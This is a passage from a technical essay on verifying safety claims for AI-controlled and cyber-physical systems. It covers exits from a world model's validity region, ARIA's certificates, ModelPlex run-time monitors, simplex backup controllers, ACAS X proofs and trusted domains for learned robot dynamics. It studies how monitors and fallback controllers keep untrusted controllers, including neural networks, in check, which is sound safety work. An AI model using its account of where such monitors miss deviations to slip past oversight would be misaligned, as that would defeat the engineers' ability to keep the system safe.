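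To certify the ten-step system this way, engineers would have to reduce its exit probability from 0.01 to about 0.004 per step. Existing verifiers can do this kind of calculation. Schröer and colleagues use the verifier Caesar on a network protocol that gives up on a packet after too many failed attempts. The specification requires that the protocol give up with probability at most 1 − (1 − 0.01ᵐ)ⁿ, for n packets with up to m attempts each. With one attempt and ten packets, this bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is the same kind of calculation as for ten steps with a possible exit at each.

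### When "havoc" and failure give different answers

`havoc` applies to particular variables, so an engineer can discard some knowledge and keep the rest. For the tank, the program could apply `havoc` to the pressure but keep the fact that a shut valve stops the water. If the pressure leaves its range while the valve is shut, the verifier can prove that keeping the valve shut prevents an overflow. With an absorbing state labelled as harm, the same exit counts as an overflow whatever a backup controller does afterwards.

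The timing of an exit can also change the worst case. Suppose that, once outside V, the ten-step system needs at least one more step before it can cause harm. An exit in the tenth step then can't lead to harm within the ten steps, so the worst case under `havoc` is 9.6%. An absorbing state would still count that exit, so the total would remain 10.5%.

Some specifications limit the expected amount of damage instead of the probability of harm. Under such a specification, `havoc` allows unlimited damage after an exit, so no finite limit holds. An absorbing state instead adds whatever amount of damage the engineer assigns to it. At £10,000 per exit, exits would add about £950 to the ten-step system's expected damage. This is convenient, but someone has to justify the assigned amount.

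Counting exits as harm can even be the less cautious choice. Dalrymple's do-nothing specification, for example, excludes harm that would have happened without the AI. If the AI does nothing, the valve stays shut all day and the tank's level leaves V. If every exit counts as harm, the household would have been harmed anyway, so an overflow that the AI causes would not count against it. `havoc` avoids this because its worst case includes the possibility that the household would have been fine without the AI, in which case the overflow counts in full.

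### Default values and undefined results

Many proof assistants avoid special rules for undefined cases by giving every function a value for every input. In Lean, for example, 1/0 is 0. This lets mathematicians write a division without first proving that the denominator isn't zero. The logic stays consistent because theorems that would fail for a zero denominator explicitly require a nonzero one.

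The risk is in specifications. The braking car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. On ice so smooth that the brakes have no effect, a is 0, and the formula gives a stopping distance of 0 metres in Lean, which defines division by zero as 0. The formal claim "the car stops within 100 metres" is then true, and a correct checker would accept a proof of it.

For the ten-step system, let d be the probability of harm that the model returns by default for a run that has left V. The total probability of harm is then 0.0095 + 0.0952d, which ranges from 0.95% when d is 0 to 10.5% when d is 1. The system passes for any d up to about 0.42. A neural network used as a simulator effectively has such a default for every state outside its training data, and nobody has chosen or checked those defaults.

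The same formula is valid if someone has proved the value of d. Suppose a backup controller has its own model, which covers the states to which the system can exit, and there is a proof that the controller causes harm in at most 40% of exits. The total is then 4.8%, and the ten-step system can be certified.

Three-valued logics add the value "undefined" to true and false. In the logician Stephen Kleene's version, a compound statement still has a definite value if the undefined part cannot affect it. For example, "A or B" is true if A is true, whatever B is. Applied to the ten-step system, this makes 0.95% of runs harmful, 89.5% harmless and 9.5% undefined. If the specification permitted harm in 12% of runs, it would be true, because the limit would hold even if every undefined run were harmful. With a limit of 0.5% it would be false. With a limit of 5% it is undefined, so the system gets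 no certificate. But "undefined" is more informative than a plain refusal, because engineers can see from it that better knowledge of the exits could change the result.

Other languages prevent such queries. In PVS, a proof assistant from SRI International, a denominator has the type "non-zero number", and anyone who writes 1/x has to prove that x isn't zero. The tools for Event-B, a method for modelling systems such as train controls, generate a similar proof obligation when a model applies a function to an argument that might be outside the function's domain.

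Engineers could make V the domain of the world model in the same way. Every prediction would then require a proof that the current state lies in V. Verification of the ten-step system would fail at the second step, because the system may have left V in the first. This has the same effect as writing `assert V` before every prediction, except that engineers can't forget it, because the language generates the proof obligation. They could still write a case distinction, such as "inside V, use the model; outside V, count the run as harm", and anyone auditing the model could then see how they decided to treat exits from V.

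### Missing probability in ARIA's plans

In an appendix to version 1.1 of his thesis, Dalrymple proposes a semantics for models with gaps. He describes partiality, where a model gives no outcome for some runs, as a form of "epistemic conservatism" (roughly, caution about what one claims to know) that is distinct from both probability and Knightian uncertainty. He would like to represent all three with sets of subprobability distributions, whose probabilities add up to at most 1. For the ten-step system, the distribution could assign 0.0095 to harm and 0.8953 to ten steps without harm. The missing 0.0952 is the probability of an exit.

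The engineer's phrasing of the claim determines whether the missing probability counts as harm. Normally, "the probability of harm is at most 5%" and "the probability of no harm is at least 95%" mean the same thing. With missing probability, the first claim passes because the probability of harm is 0.95%, but the second fails because the probability of no harm is 89.5%. ARIA's certificates allow either claim, and an engineer might not notice the difference.

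Program verifiers have the same problem with programs that never finish. The ordinary weakest preexpectation counts an endless run as zero, while the liberal version adds the probability of endless runs to the result. In an example from Schröer and colleagues, a protocol by Michael Rabin chooses one of several competing processes by coin tosses. The liberal version gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the protocol either selects exactly one process or runs forever. If an engineer modelled exits as endless runs, the ordinary version would give the ten-step system an 89.5% probability of no harm, and the liberal one 99.0%.

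In Caesar, an engineer chooses between the two with an annotation, `@wp` or `@wlp`. A third annotation, `@cwp`, calculates conditional expected values. If the engineer used it to calculate the probability of harm given that the system stays inside V or causes harm before it can exit, the result would be 0.0095/0.9048, about 1.05%. All of these numbers are correct, but readers could not interpret a certificate that contained only one of them.

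Probability also goes missing when a verifier unrolls a loop, following it for a fixed number of rounds and leaving out the rest. The probability that the ten-step system has caused harm or exited within four steps is only 4.3%, so a check that stopped there would pass even if it counted every exit as harm. Unrolling can show that an upper bound is false but cannot prove it true, and Schröer and colleagues list unrolling with an upper bound among the combinations that Caesar's warnings cover.

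### Sets that count an exit as no harm

The sets Dalrymple has in mind come from two sources. *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) studies when programs with random choices, unspecified choices and termination are equivalent. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making under Knightian uncertainty. According to Dalrymple, Kosoy arrived at much the same structure independently and for reasons of AI safety.

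The sets are ⊥-closed ("bottom-closed"), which means that if a set contains a subprobability distribution, it also contains every other one that assigns the same or a lower probability to each outcome. The set for the ten-step system contains the pair (0.0095, 0.8953) for harm and no harm, so it also contains (0.0095, 0.5), (0, 0.8953) and (0, 0). A claim holds for the set if it holds for every member.

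The largest probability of harm in this set is 0.0095, so the claim "harm has probability at most 5%" passes. This check counts the missing probability as no harm. The more cautious claim, "no harm has probability at least 95%", always fails, even for a system that never leaves V and never causes harm, because every ⊥-closed set contains (0, 0), where the probability of no harm is 0.

The same follows for Kosoy's sets if they are ⊥-closed, as Dalrymple describes them. A decision rule based on the largest expected loss would count missing probability as a loss of zero. Under a rule based on the smallest expected reward, every system would score zero if rewards can't be negative, so the scores wouldn't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Partiality combined with an upper bound on harm gives the least cautious result in the table at the start, even though partiality may well be a cautious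 way to describe what one knows.

An exit to which nobody can attach a probability fares even worse. Mio and colleagues characterise the ⊥-closed sets by a list of equations, one of which is

x ⊕ ⋆ = x.

Here ⊕ is an unspecified choice between two behaviours and ⋆ is termination. If ⋆ stands for an exit, the equation makes a system that might exit equivalent to one that never does. A model with this semantics would therefore omit the possibility that the tank's pressure leaves its range.

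An exit with a known probability remains visible because it lowers the probabilities of the other outcomes. Mio and colleagues also study a version with an additional equation, the "black-hole axiom", which makes any chance of termination, however small, equivalent to certain termination. The ten-step system would then have no result, much as with an assertion. But this version can also hide exits. If a set contains both complete distributions and some with missing probability, only the complete ones remain. Suppose nobody knows which of two water mains supplies the tank. One always has a pressure of 3 bar, and the other has a 1% chance of exceeding 4 bar. The model would drop the second main and keep the harmless one. Mio and colleagues say that the black-hole axiom is unsuitable for some models.

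The safest option seems to be the third in their paper, which uses neither equation and treats ⋆ as one more outcome with its own probability. A verifier can then bound the combined probability of harm and exit at 10.5%. Alternatively, engineers could keep the ⊥-closed sets but label every exit as harm before building them, which also gives a maximum probability of harm of 10.5%.

### Unknowns with names

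In the same appendix, Dalrymple records a further problem that participants raised at the programme's first workshop in December 2023. When these kinds of uncertainty are combined, the order of two independent steps can affect the result. The participants asked whether naming the unknowns would help. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) has since worked out this idea for probability and Knightian uncertainty.

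A version of the tank shows why the names of unknowns matter for exits. Suppose that the day's pressure is either high or low and nobody knows which. A random fault affects the inlet on 4% of days and causes an overflow if the pressure is high. On another 4% of days, demand is unusually large, and the level falls out of V if the pressure is low. The probability of harm is 4% and that of exit is 0 if the pressure is high, and these values are swapped if it is low. The sum is 4% in either case, so the tank passes a 5% limit. But if the verifier treats the pressure in the two scenarios as separate unknowns, it combines high pressure in one with low pressure in the other, gets a sum of 8%, and fails the tank.

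Distinguishing these two cases in a programming language is surprisingly hard. Liell-Cock and Staton list some natural rules for rewriting programs: you can swap independent steps, remove steps whose results are never used, and move a step that begins both branches of an "if" in front of it. They show that a language that follows all these rules, and has no names for its unknowns, must treat a program with one shared unknown as equivalent to a program with two separate ones. They solve this by naming each Knightian choice. Choices that share a name always have the same result, and others can differ. They prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than those from the usual approach with sets of distributions, and are sometimes tighter.

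If worst-case bounds on harm before exit and on exit are proved separately, engineers can always safely add them, but doing so can lead them to reject a system whose two worst cases cannot occur together. Proving a bound on the sum directly, with named unknowns, avoids this.

Liell-Cock and Staton don't solve the problem for partiality. If a step loses 9.5% of the probability, less remains for every later step, even if none of them uses its result, so the program isn't equivalent to the same program without that step. Their framework therefore uses only distributions that add up to 1, and a modeller must represent an exit as an explicit outcome. That restriction may be an advantage for safety proofs. It is also compatible with the current version of ARIA's thesis, in which Ammann asks the theory teams for a framework that covers Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, without listing partiality.

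## ModelPlex and monitors derived from a safety proof

However a proof treats exits from V, a running system needs a run-time monitor to detect them. An engineer who writes the monitor by hand can easily leave out a condition that the proof needs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from the same model that the safety proof uses, and proves that the derivation is correct. ARIA's plans for monitoring call for a similar comparison between data and model, but ModelPlex already exists as software.

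The safety proof establishes a statement of the form

A → [α*]S.

Here α models one pass through the control loop, in which the controller chooses a command and the physical surroundings respond for a short time. The star stands for any number of passes, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the modelled loop starts in a state satisfying A, S is true after every run. The proof uses a condition J, called an invariant. A implies J, each pass preserves J, and J implies S.

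This notation belongs to differential dynamic logic, which *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) introduces. Its programs combine ordinary commands with differential equations for continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X handles the proofs. An engineer can write V into a program as a test, which discards every run that fails it, or as a domain attached to a differential equation, which lets the motion continue only while V is true. Both work like `assume V`, so the proof doesn't cover runs that leave V. ModelPlex turns these assumptions into checks on measurements.

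Attempting the proof already reveals some missing assumptions. In Platzer's example, the goal is to prove that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it was dropped from. The prover cannot establish this until the engineer adds, among other things, the assumptions that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls it down. But the attempt would never reveal a missing assumption about wind, because the model has no variable for it.

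### One cycle of a braking car

The self-driving car from the earlier example, whose brakes slow it by at least 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, can show how the method works. Let d be the distance to an obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. Every half second, the controller either keeps the speed constant or brakes, and it may keep the speed only if the car could still stop afterwards. One pass through the loop is

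α = ((?(d − 0.5v ≥ v²/14); a := 0) ∪ (a := ∗; ?(−10 ≤ a ≤ −7))); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 0.5}

The sign ∪ separates the controller's two options, a := ∗ allows any acceleration, and the question marks are tests. Inside the curly brackets, a prime marks a rate of change. The conditions after "&" are the domain, in which the car does not roll backwards and the controller acts again within half a second. The invariant J is d ≥ v²/14, which means the obstacle is at least one stopping distance away. The starting condition A can be the same as J, and S is d ≥ 0.

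The monitor compares two successive measurements, (d, v) and (d⁺, v⁺), and passes if at least one run of α leads from one to the other. Evaluating this directly while the car is moving would be slow, because it involves a differential equation and an unknown deceleration. KeYmaera X therefore transforms the condition into plain arithmetic in advance, and proves each step of the transformation. For measurements exactly half a second apart and a car that is still moving, the arithmetic comes down to two cases, one of which has to hold:

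- **constant speed:** d − 0.5v ≥ v²/14, v⁺ = v and d⁺ = d − 0.5v
- **braking:** 3.5 ≤ v − v⁺ ≤ 5 and d⁺ = d − (v + v⁺)/4

| Cycle | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 86 m, 28 m/s | 72 m, 28 m/s | Passes |
| Braking on a dry road | 72 m, 28 m/s | 59 m, 24 m/s | Passes: the car lost 4 m/s |
| Braking on a wet road | 72 m, 28 m/s | 58.4 m, 26.5 m/s | Fails: the car lost only 1.5 m/s |

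Mitsch and Platzer derive a similar formula for a water tank and point out that a person could easily get it wrong. Someone might overlook that the domain has to hold at both measurements, or might read "t := 0" in the program and check that the clock shows zero, although it has been running since that reset.

A monitor for S or J would be simpler, but it would raise the alarm too late. S becomes false only once the car has hit the obstacle. On the wet road, J is still true at the next measurement after the table's failed check and false at the one after that, so a monitor for J would raise the alarm one second later than ModelPlex does.

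### What a passed or failed check establishes

According to the correctness theorem, if J was true at the previous measurement and the check passes, J is true at the current one. A car that starts in a state satisfying A is therefore safe at every measurement as long as every check passes. It stays safe afterwards as long as the real car behaves as the model describes.

A passed check is evidence only about the half second that has just ended. Suppose the road was already wet when the car drove at constant speed from 86 to 72 metres from the obstacle. The check passed because driving at constant speed doesn't depend on the brakes. But if the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on the wet road, it needs 131 metres to stop from 28 metres per second, so a collision was already unavoidable before any check could fail.

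The theorem also assumes that anything the model leaves unchanged stays the same in reality. If an engineer treats the water tank's pressure P as a constant, the monitor won't check it. Adding "P := ∗; ?(2 ≤ P ≤ 4)" to the loop lets the pressure vary within V, and the monitor then checks that each new reading is between 2 and 4 bar. An engineer could add a variable for the road surface in the same way. If a sensor can tell wet from dry, the monitor would then raise the alarm when the rain starts instead of at the first attempt to brake. Conditions in V are therefore worth modeling as variables, even if the safety proof would work with constants.

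If a check fails, the safety proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. For example, brakes that slowed the car by 12 metres per second squared would fail the check because the model allows at most 10.

The monitor detects failures of the physical model only after they happen, by their effects, but software can inspect a command before it reaches the brakes. ModelPlex does this with a separate controller monitor, which replaces any command that the model doesn't allow with one that has been proved safe. The controller can then be an untrusted program, and Platzer describes wrapping a reinforcement learning system in such a monitor.

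Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a recovery theorem for each kind of failure. If the controller proposes a bad command and the backup replaces it in time, J stays true. If the physics deviates from the model, J would have stayed true had the backup taken over at the start of that cycle, but the check fails only after that moment has passed. This second theorem also assumes that the physics follows the model once the backup is in charge, which is doubtful right after a measurement that contradicts the model.

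A third monitor, the prediction monitor, partly makes up for this. Before a command takes effect, it checks whether J would still hold after the next cycle if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If so, the system is safe at the next measurement even if the model is wrong by that much. This protection covers only one cycle at a time. Suppose the stated deviation allows for brakes as weak as 3 metres per second squared. With 72 metres left at 28 metres per second, the worst next state is 58.4 metres at 26.5 metres per second. J holds there, so the prediction monitor accepts the command. If the road stays wet, the car hits the obstacle about three seconds later at almost 19 metres per second. To prevent this, the engineer has to base J on the weaker brakes, as d ≥ v²/6.

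### Noisy sensors and drift

Real measurements never satisfy an equation such as v⁺ = v exactly. In the extended method of Mitsch and Platzer, each sensor has a known maximum error Δ, and the monitor checks whether some true values within Δ of the readings would fit the model. It also checks whether some actuator disturbance within the permitted range could have produced the result. The controller must choose commands that preserve J for all the possible true values, because the readings don't determine which is correct.

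Comparing only consecutive measurements can miss slow drift. Suppose an aircraft's model assumes that another plane flies at constant speed, and the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so the readings 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pass each comparison. But the first reading implies a true speed of at most 0.60 and the third a true speed of at least 0.70, so the speed must have changed. Over n steps, such drift can reach 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the sensor's maximum error. Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed a second version of the monitor that tracks the range of true values compatible with all readings so far. In the example, this range is empty after the third reading, and the monitor raises an alarm.

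Both versions assume that the sensor's error never exceeds Δ. Such a bound may be impossible to state for a condition that software has to infer from camera images.

In simulations with random disturbances, the monitors for noisy sensors were useful but imperfect. In a water tank example, 6% of the cycles without an alarm should have had one. In a flight example, the monitor missed no deviations but raised false alarms in 19% of the cycles that fit the model. The missed alarms are consistent with the correctness theorem, which guarantees that J stays true, not that the monitor detects every deviation.

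Deriving the monitors takes moderate computing effort. The simplest monitor, for the water tank with perfect sensors, has 19 arithmetic and logical operators. The largest, for a ground robot with noisy sensors, has 10,980. KeYmaera X and the external solvers took about half an hour to check the robot's safety proof and derive this monitor.

A correct formula must still be translated correctly into a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated an executable controller and its monitors, with proofs for each stage, and tried the result on off-the-shelf robot hardware. They used three proof systems, one of which also verified the reasoning of KeYmaera X, so a bug in one prover is less likely to go unnoticed. The proofs leave open whether the physical model is faithful, so the monitors check this as the robot moves. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential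 Dynamic Logic*, later work extended the approach to ground robots that follow waypoints and used games to cover a wider range of models.

### When the backup has to take over

An alarm is useful only if something can still respond to it. The usual design for this is the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that is not fully verified, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches from the first to the second. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional form, in which engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then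 pulls up.

Requiring the baseline controller to be certified in advance excludes many good controllers, such as neural networks. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. The system calculates the path that would result if the advanced controller's next command took effect and the baseline controller then took over. If the whole path is safe, the system accepts the command and stores the path. If not, it follows the last safe path it stored. The baseline controller can therefore make mistakes, because the system never replaces a safe stored path with an unsafe one. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture is safe and apply it to the coordination of several robots and to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. In the aircraft study, neural networks provably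 prevented collisions although they occasionally issued unsafe commands. These proofs again hold only relative to a model, which the software needs to calculate the path.

In every version, the switch must happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. Let R be the set of states from which the backup provably keeps the system safe, and let τ be the longest possible time from a check until the backup takes full effect. The decision module may leave the advanced controller in charge only if, whatever that controller does, every state the system could reach within τ is in R.

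For the car, let τ be one second: half a second until the next check and half a second until the brakes respond fully. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that second. The car then travels v + 1 metres and reaches a speed of v + 2. If the backup's brakes slow the car by b, the condition is

d ≥ v + 1 + (v + 2)²/2b.

With the obstacle just coming into view at 100 metres, this limits the speed at which the car may drive:

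| Braking the backup can rely on | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (dry road) | 29.2 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 19.8 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 11.2 m/s |

The speed limit for wet roads was 24 metres per second before the calculation included reaction time, so one second of delay lowers the limit by more than 4 metres per second.

Both b and the set of states reachable within τ must come from the backup's wider model, because the physics has already departed from the main model by the time the monitor detects the mismatch. If the monitor raised the alarm because the car failed to decelerate at 7 metres per second squared, a backup proof that assumes the same deceleration can't guarantee safety either.

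The chain of backup models has to end, and Mitsch and Platzer say that guarantees are impossible if reality can deviate from the model without limit. If nobody can state such a limit, their monitors still detect deviations at the measurements, but the backup's response is only a best effort.

Where the chain should end depends on the system. A car can stop, and once stopped on level ground it stays safe under very weak assumptions about its brakes. An aircraft has no comparable state in mid-air, so its last backup must rely on a model of flight.

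### Collision warnings for aircraft

ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots how to avoid a collision with another aircraft, called the intruder. It gives only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its purpose is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

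ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores that is far too large for a direct proof, with more than 29 million regions between which it interpolates. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out, for each kind of advice, a region of positions and speeds in which following it is provably safe. They then compared these regions with the table. The proof holds under the following conditions:

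- The two aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity relative to each other.
- The intruder's climb or descent rate stays constant.
- The pilot begins to comply within a set delay, typically 5 seconds for a first warning.
- The pilot then accelerates towards the advised rate by at least a set amount, typically a quarter of gravity.
- The aircraft's vertical acceleration never exceeds a set maximum, usually half of gravity.

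Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other head-on at 1,000 feet per second. The pilot reacts at once to the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft needs about 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and 5.6 seconds in total to climb 100 feet. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 6,100 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the required distance grows by 5,000 feet. The proof is stricter, because it also allows the pilot to accelerate the wrong way during the delay.

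These regions differ from the validity region V. An aircraft that is too close to the intruder is outside the safe region for the advice, but the model still describes its flight correctly. If the intruder turns, the model is wrong. Only the listed conditions belong to V, and they can fail, as they did in the 2002 collision over the German town of Überlingen, where an earlier warning system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

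Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice in all 648 billion states stored in the table, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proven condition while some other advice met it. Assuming the pilot follows the first advice forever, they found about 15 billion counterexamples. But ACAS X can correct its advice later, so they also proved a condition for advice that a later instruction can still make safe. This condition is designed to find points of no return, the states that a backup's timing rule has to exclude. Under this condition, they found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. With the longest delays, raising the assumed maximum acceleration from almost zero to half that of gravity increased the number 28-fold.

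A counterexample may be safe, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. Finding no counterexamples would not prove the system safe either, because the comparison assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds and does not cover states between the table's entries. The comparison revealed unexpected behaviour in the version of ACAS X that Jeannin and colleagues tested, and the developers used counterexamples to stress-test the full system.

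Jeannin and colleagues defined each safe region in two ways. One definition refers to all future moments and suits a proof, while the other is an explicit formula that a computer can evaluate quickly for billions of states. They found it much harder to prove safety directly for the explicit formula, so they proved the two definitions equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) applies refinement, a formal relation between programs, to the same ACAS X theorem to carry the safety result over to the explicit formula. Engineers who rewrite a condition so that a monitor can evaluate it also need to carry the safety result over to the new version.

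Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, extend the proofs to intruders that manoeuvre. They treat an encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, and prove that the pilot who receives the advice can always avoid a collision, even if the intruder makes the worst possible moves. This widens V considerably, but the proof still needs an upper limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. They consider it reasonable to infer that limit from the intruder's aircraft type, but this would be difficult for an unidentified drone.

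## Proving that a robot stays where its learned model is accurate

A backup controller needs a model that covers states outside V. Engineers don't need a backup controller if they can prove that the system never leaves V, which also makes the exit term in the bound on harm zero. Such a proof is sometimes possible for a robot's own position, speed and commands, but not for the weather or a town's water main.

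Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) gave an early proof of this kind in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, for robots whose world model is a neural network. They define a trusted domain, a region around the training data in which the model's error has a known limit. A planner accepts only paths that should keep the real robot inside this region.

### A limit on the model's error

Let f(x, u) be the state that the real robot reaches one time step after it receives the command u in state x, and let g(x, u) be the network's prediction. At each training point, the engineers know the error f − g because they recorded what the robot did. For other points they need a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the error can change: between two points a distance s apart, it changes by at most L × s. At any new point, therefore,

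error ≤ L × (distance to a training point) + (error at that training point).

Knuth and colleagues turn this into a single limit for the whole trusted domain D:

ε = L·b + e

Here b is the longest distance from any point in D to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at any training point. In one of the paper's examples, a straight line approximates a curve on the interval from −1 to 2. With L ≈ 0.19, b ≈ 0.36 and e ≈ 0.12, the line is off by at most about 0.19 anywhere on that interval.

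D consists of all points within r of a listed training point, where the list leaves out training points with unusually large errors. The validity statement is that if (x, u) lies in D, the prediction is accurate to within ε. A program can evaluate this condition by measuring distances to the listed points.

But the method needs a lot of data. The paper's quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has six state variables and six commands, which makes twelve dimensions. Halving b would therefore take about 2¹² = 4,096 times as many training points as the 9 million that Knuth and colleagues used.

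### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

L depends on the real robot, so engineers cannot calculate it from the network alone. Knuth and colleagues take new measurements at random pairs of points in D and divide the difference between the model's errors at the two points by the distance between them. The largest such slope in a batch of pairs is usually below L, because the batch probably doesn't contain the steepest pair. They therefore collect the largest slope from each of many batches and apply extreme value theory, according to which the maxima of very large batches follow one of three types of distribution. If they follow the reverse Weibull type, which has a finite upper end, that end is L.

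The method then adds a margin so that the estimate is at least L with probability 97.5%. For the quadrotor, the estimated upper end was 0.205 and the margin was 0.011. The method needs three such constants, two of which describe the network, so the probability that all three are large enough is 0.975³, or about 92.7%.

That figure holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Knuth and colleagues also test whether the slopes fit a reverse Weibull distribution, but passing the test doesn't prove that the distribution is right. If the friction in a joint changes abruptly within a tiny range of angles, the random pairs might all miss it. A checker could confirm the later steps of the proof, but it would have to accept L as an axiom.

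### Planning with a margin

The planner builds a path by trying random commands in the learned model. Because the real robot can end up as far as ε from each predicted state, the planner uses only points at least ε inside the edge of D. If L is below 1 and r is large enough, it can check this by finding a single training point within r − ε.

To keep small errors from adding up over many steps, the controller measures the robot's actual state before each step and calculates a corrected command that, in the learned model, leads exactly to the next planned state. The real robot then ends each step within ε of the planned state. The planner checks in advance that such a command exists, that the robot can carry it out, and that no obstacle lies within ε of any planned state. The corrections work only for robots with at least as many controls as state variables, which excludes most cars and aircraft.

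The published conditions seem to have a gap. D contains pairs of states and commands, but the margin ε allows only for the deviation in the state. The corrected command also differs from the planned one, so the corrected pair could lie just outside D.

### Results in simulation

Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with an ordinary one that ignores D and doesn't check whether corrected commands exist. Both planned in simulation. The table shows the largest deviation from the planned path when corrections were switched on.

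| System | Runs | Guaranteed limit ε | Largest deviation, trusted domain | Largest deviation, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

The paper's text gives 0.011 for the quadrotor instead of 0.008, but both figures are less than a tenth of the limit. Such a loose limit makes the planner reject gaps that the quadrotor could safely fly through.

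In further tests with obstacles, the quadrotor avoided collisions in all 500 runs and the arm in all 20. At 95% confidence, this puts the collision rate below about 0.6% for the quadrotor and about 14% for the arm. Both robots collided on example paths from the ordinary planner, but the paper doesn't report that planner's collision rate. For the arm, the paper's planner checked for obstacles only at random poses within ε of the path, so it could have missed one even if ε was correct.

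The two-dimensional system needed the corrections to stay inside D. Without them, it drifted out even though its plans stayed inside. It strayed from the trusted-domain plans by 12.84 on average, slightly more than from the ordinary planner's paths.

### Is the proof circular?

The proof uses the model to show that the robot stays in V, but the model is accurate only as long as the robot stays in V. This looks circular, but the argument is a valid induction. Suppose that

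1. the robot starts in V,
2. every real step that starts in V is one that the model allows, and
3. the model allows no step out of V from any state that it can reach from the start.

Suppose the robot leaves V, and consider the first step that takes it out. That step and all earlier ones start in V, so the model allows them all by condition 2. The exit step therefore starts from a state that the model can reach. Condition 3 rules out such a step, so the robot never leaves V.

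Condition 2 covers only real steps that start in V, so it is a claim about the model's accuracy that engineers can test before the robot sets off. If it also covered steps that start outside V, the argument would be circular. For a learned model, the allowed next states are those within ε of the prediction, so condition 2 is the same as the error limit. If the estimate of L is too low, condition 2 may be false, and the robot can leave V even though the proof is valid.

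The induction also covers only what the model includes. Knuth and colleagues assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the command. If they had collected the quadrotor's data in still air, a gust could make condition 2 false even while the quadrotor was in the middle of D.

### Barrier certificates and regions that are too small

Calculating every state a model can reach is often impractical. A simpler way to satisfy condition 3 is to find an invariant inside V. A barrier certificate defines such an invariant using a function B that is at most 0 at the start and positive everywhere outside V. No step the model allows may lead from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0.

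Take a robot that follows a line on the floor. In each step, its controller halves its distance x from the line, in metres, while disturbances and model error add up to 0.2 metres in either direction:

x′ = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2

The robot starts within 0.5 metres of the line, and the model is accurate in the region V, where |x| ≤ 1. The certificate can be B(x) = |x| − 0.5. A checker confirms that B is positive outside V and that a robot within 0.5 metres of the line is at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 metres away after one step. By induction, the robot always stays within 0.5 metres of the line, so it never leaves V.

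If the model is accurate only for |x| ≤ 0.3, this proof fails. The states up to a distance c from the line form an invariant only if 0.5c + 0.2 ≤ c, so c must be at least 0.4. A better certificate wouldn't help, because the robot can leave V. If it starts on the line and w is 0.2 every time, it is 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.35 metres away after successive steps. The engineers could collect data further from the line, reduce the disturbances, or improve the controller. If the controller reduced the distance to a quarter in each step, c = 0.27 would be enough.

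A learned model's error can also grow with distance from the data. Suppose all the data comes from the line and |w| can be as large as 0.1 + L|x|. The condition then becomes c ≥ 0.1/(0.5 − L). With L = 0.3, this requires c ≥ 0.5, and with L ≥ 0.5 no c is large enough, however large V is.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, found the same effect in a more general setting, where a larger L weakens the guaranteed pull back towards the planned path. Their method also works for robots with fewer controls than state variables. It keeps a margin for both the deviation in the state and the correction to the command, which closes the gap in the earlier paper. They tested it in simulation on a car, a quadrotor and a task with a deformable object that has 22 state variables. With a large radius r, D includes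 points where the model is less accurate, but a small r can split D into regions that no safe path connects.

### Continuous time

Chou and colleagues work in continuous time, where induction over time steps isn't possible. A system that moves without jumps can leave an invariant set only by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to prove that B is decreasing wherever B = 0. The model must also be accurate on that boundary.

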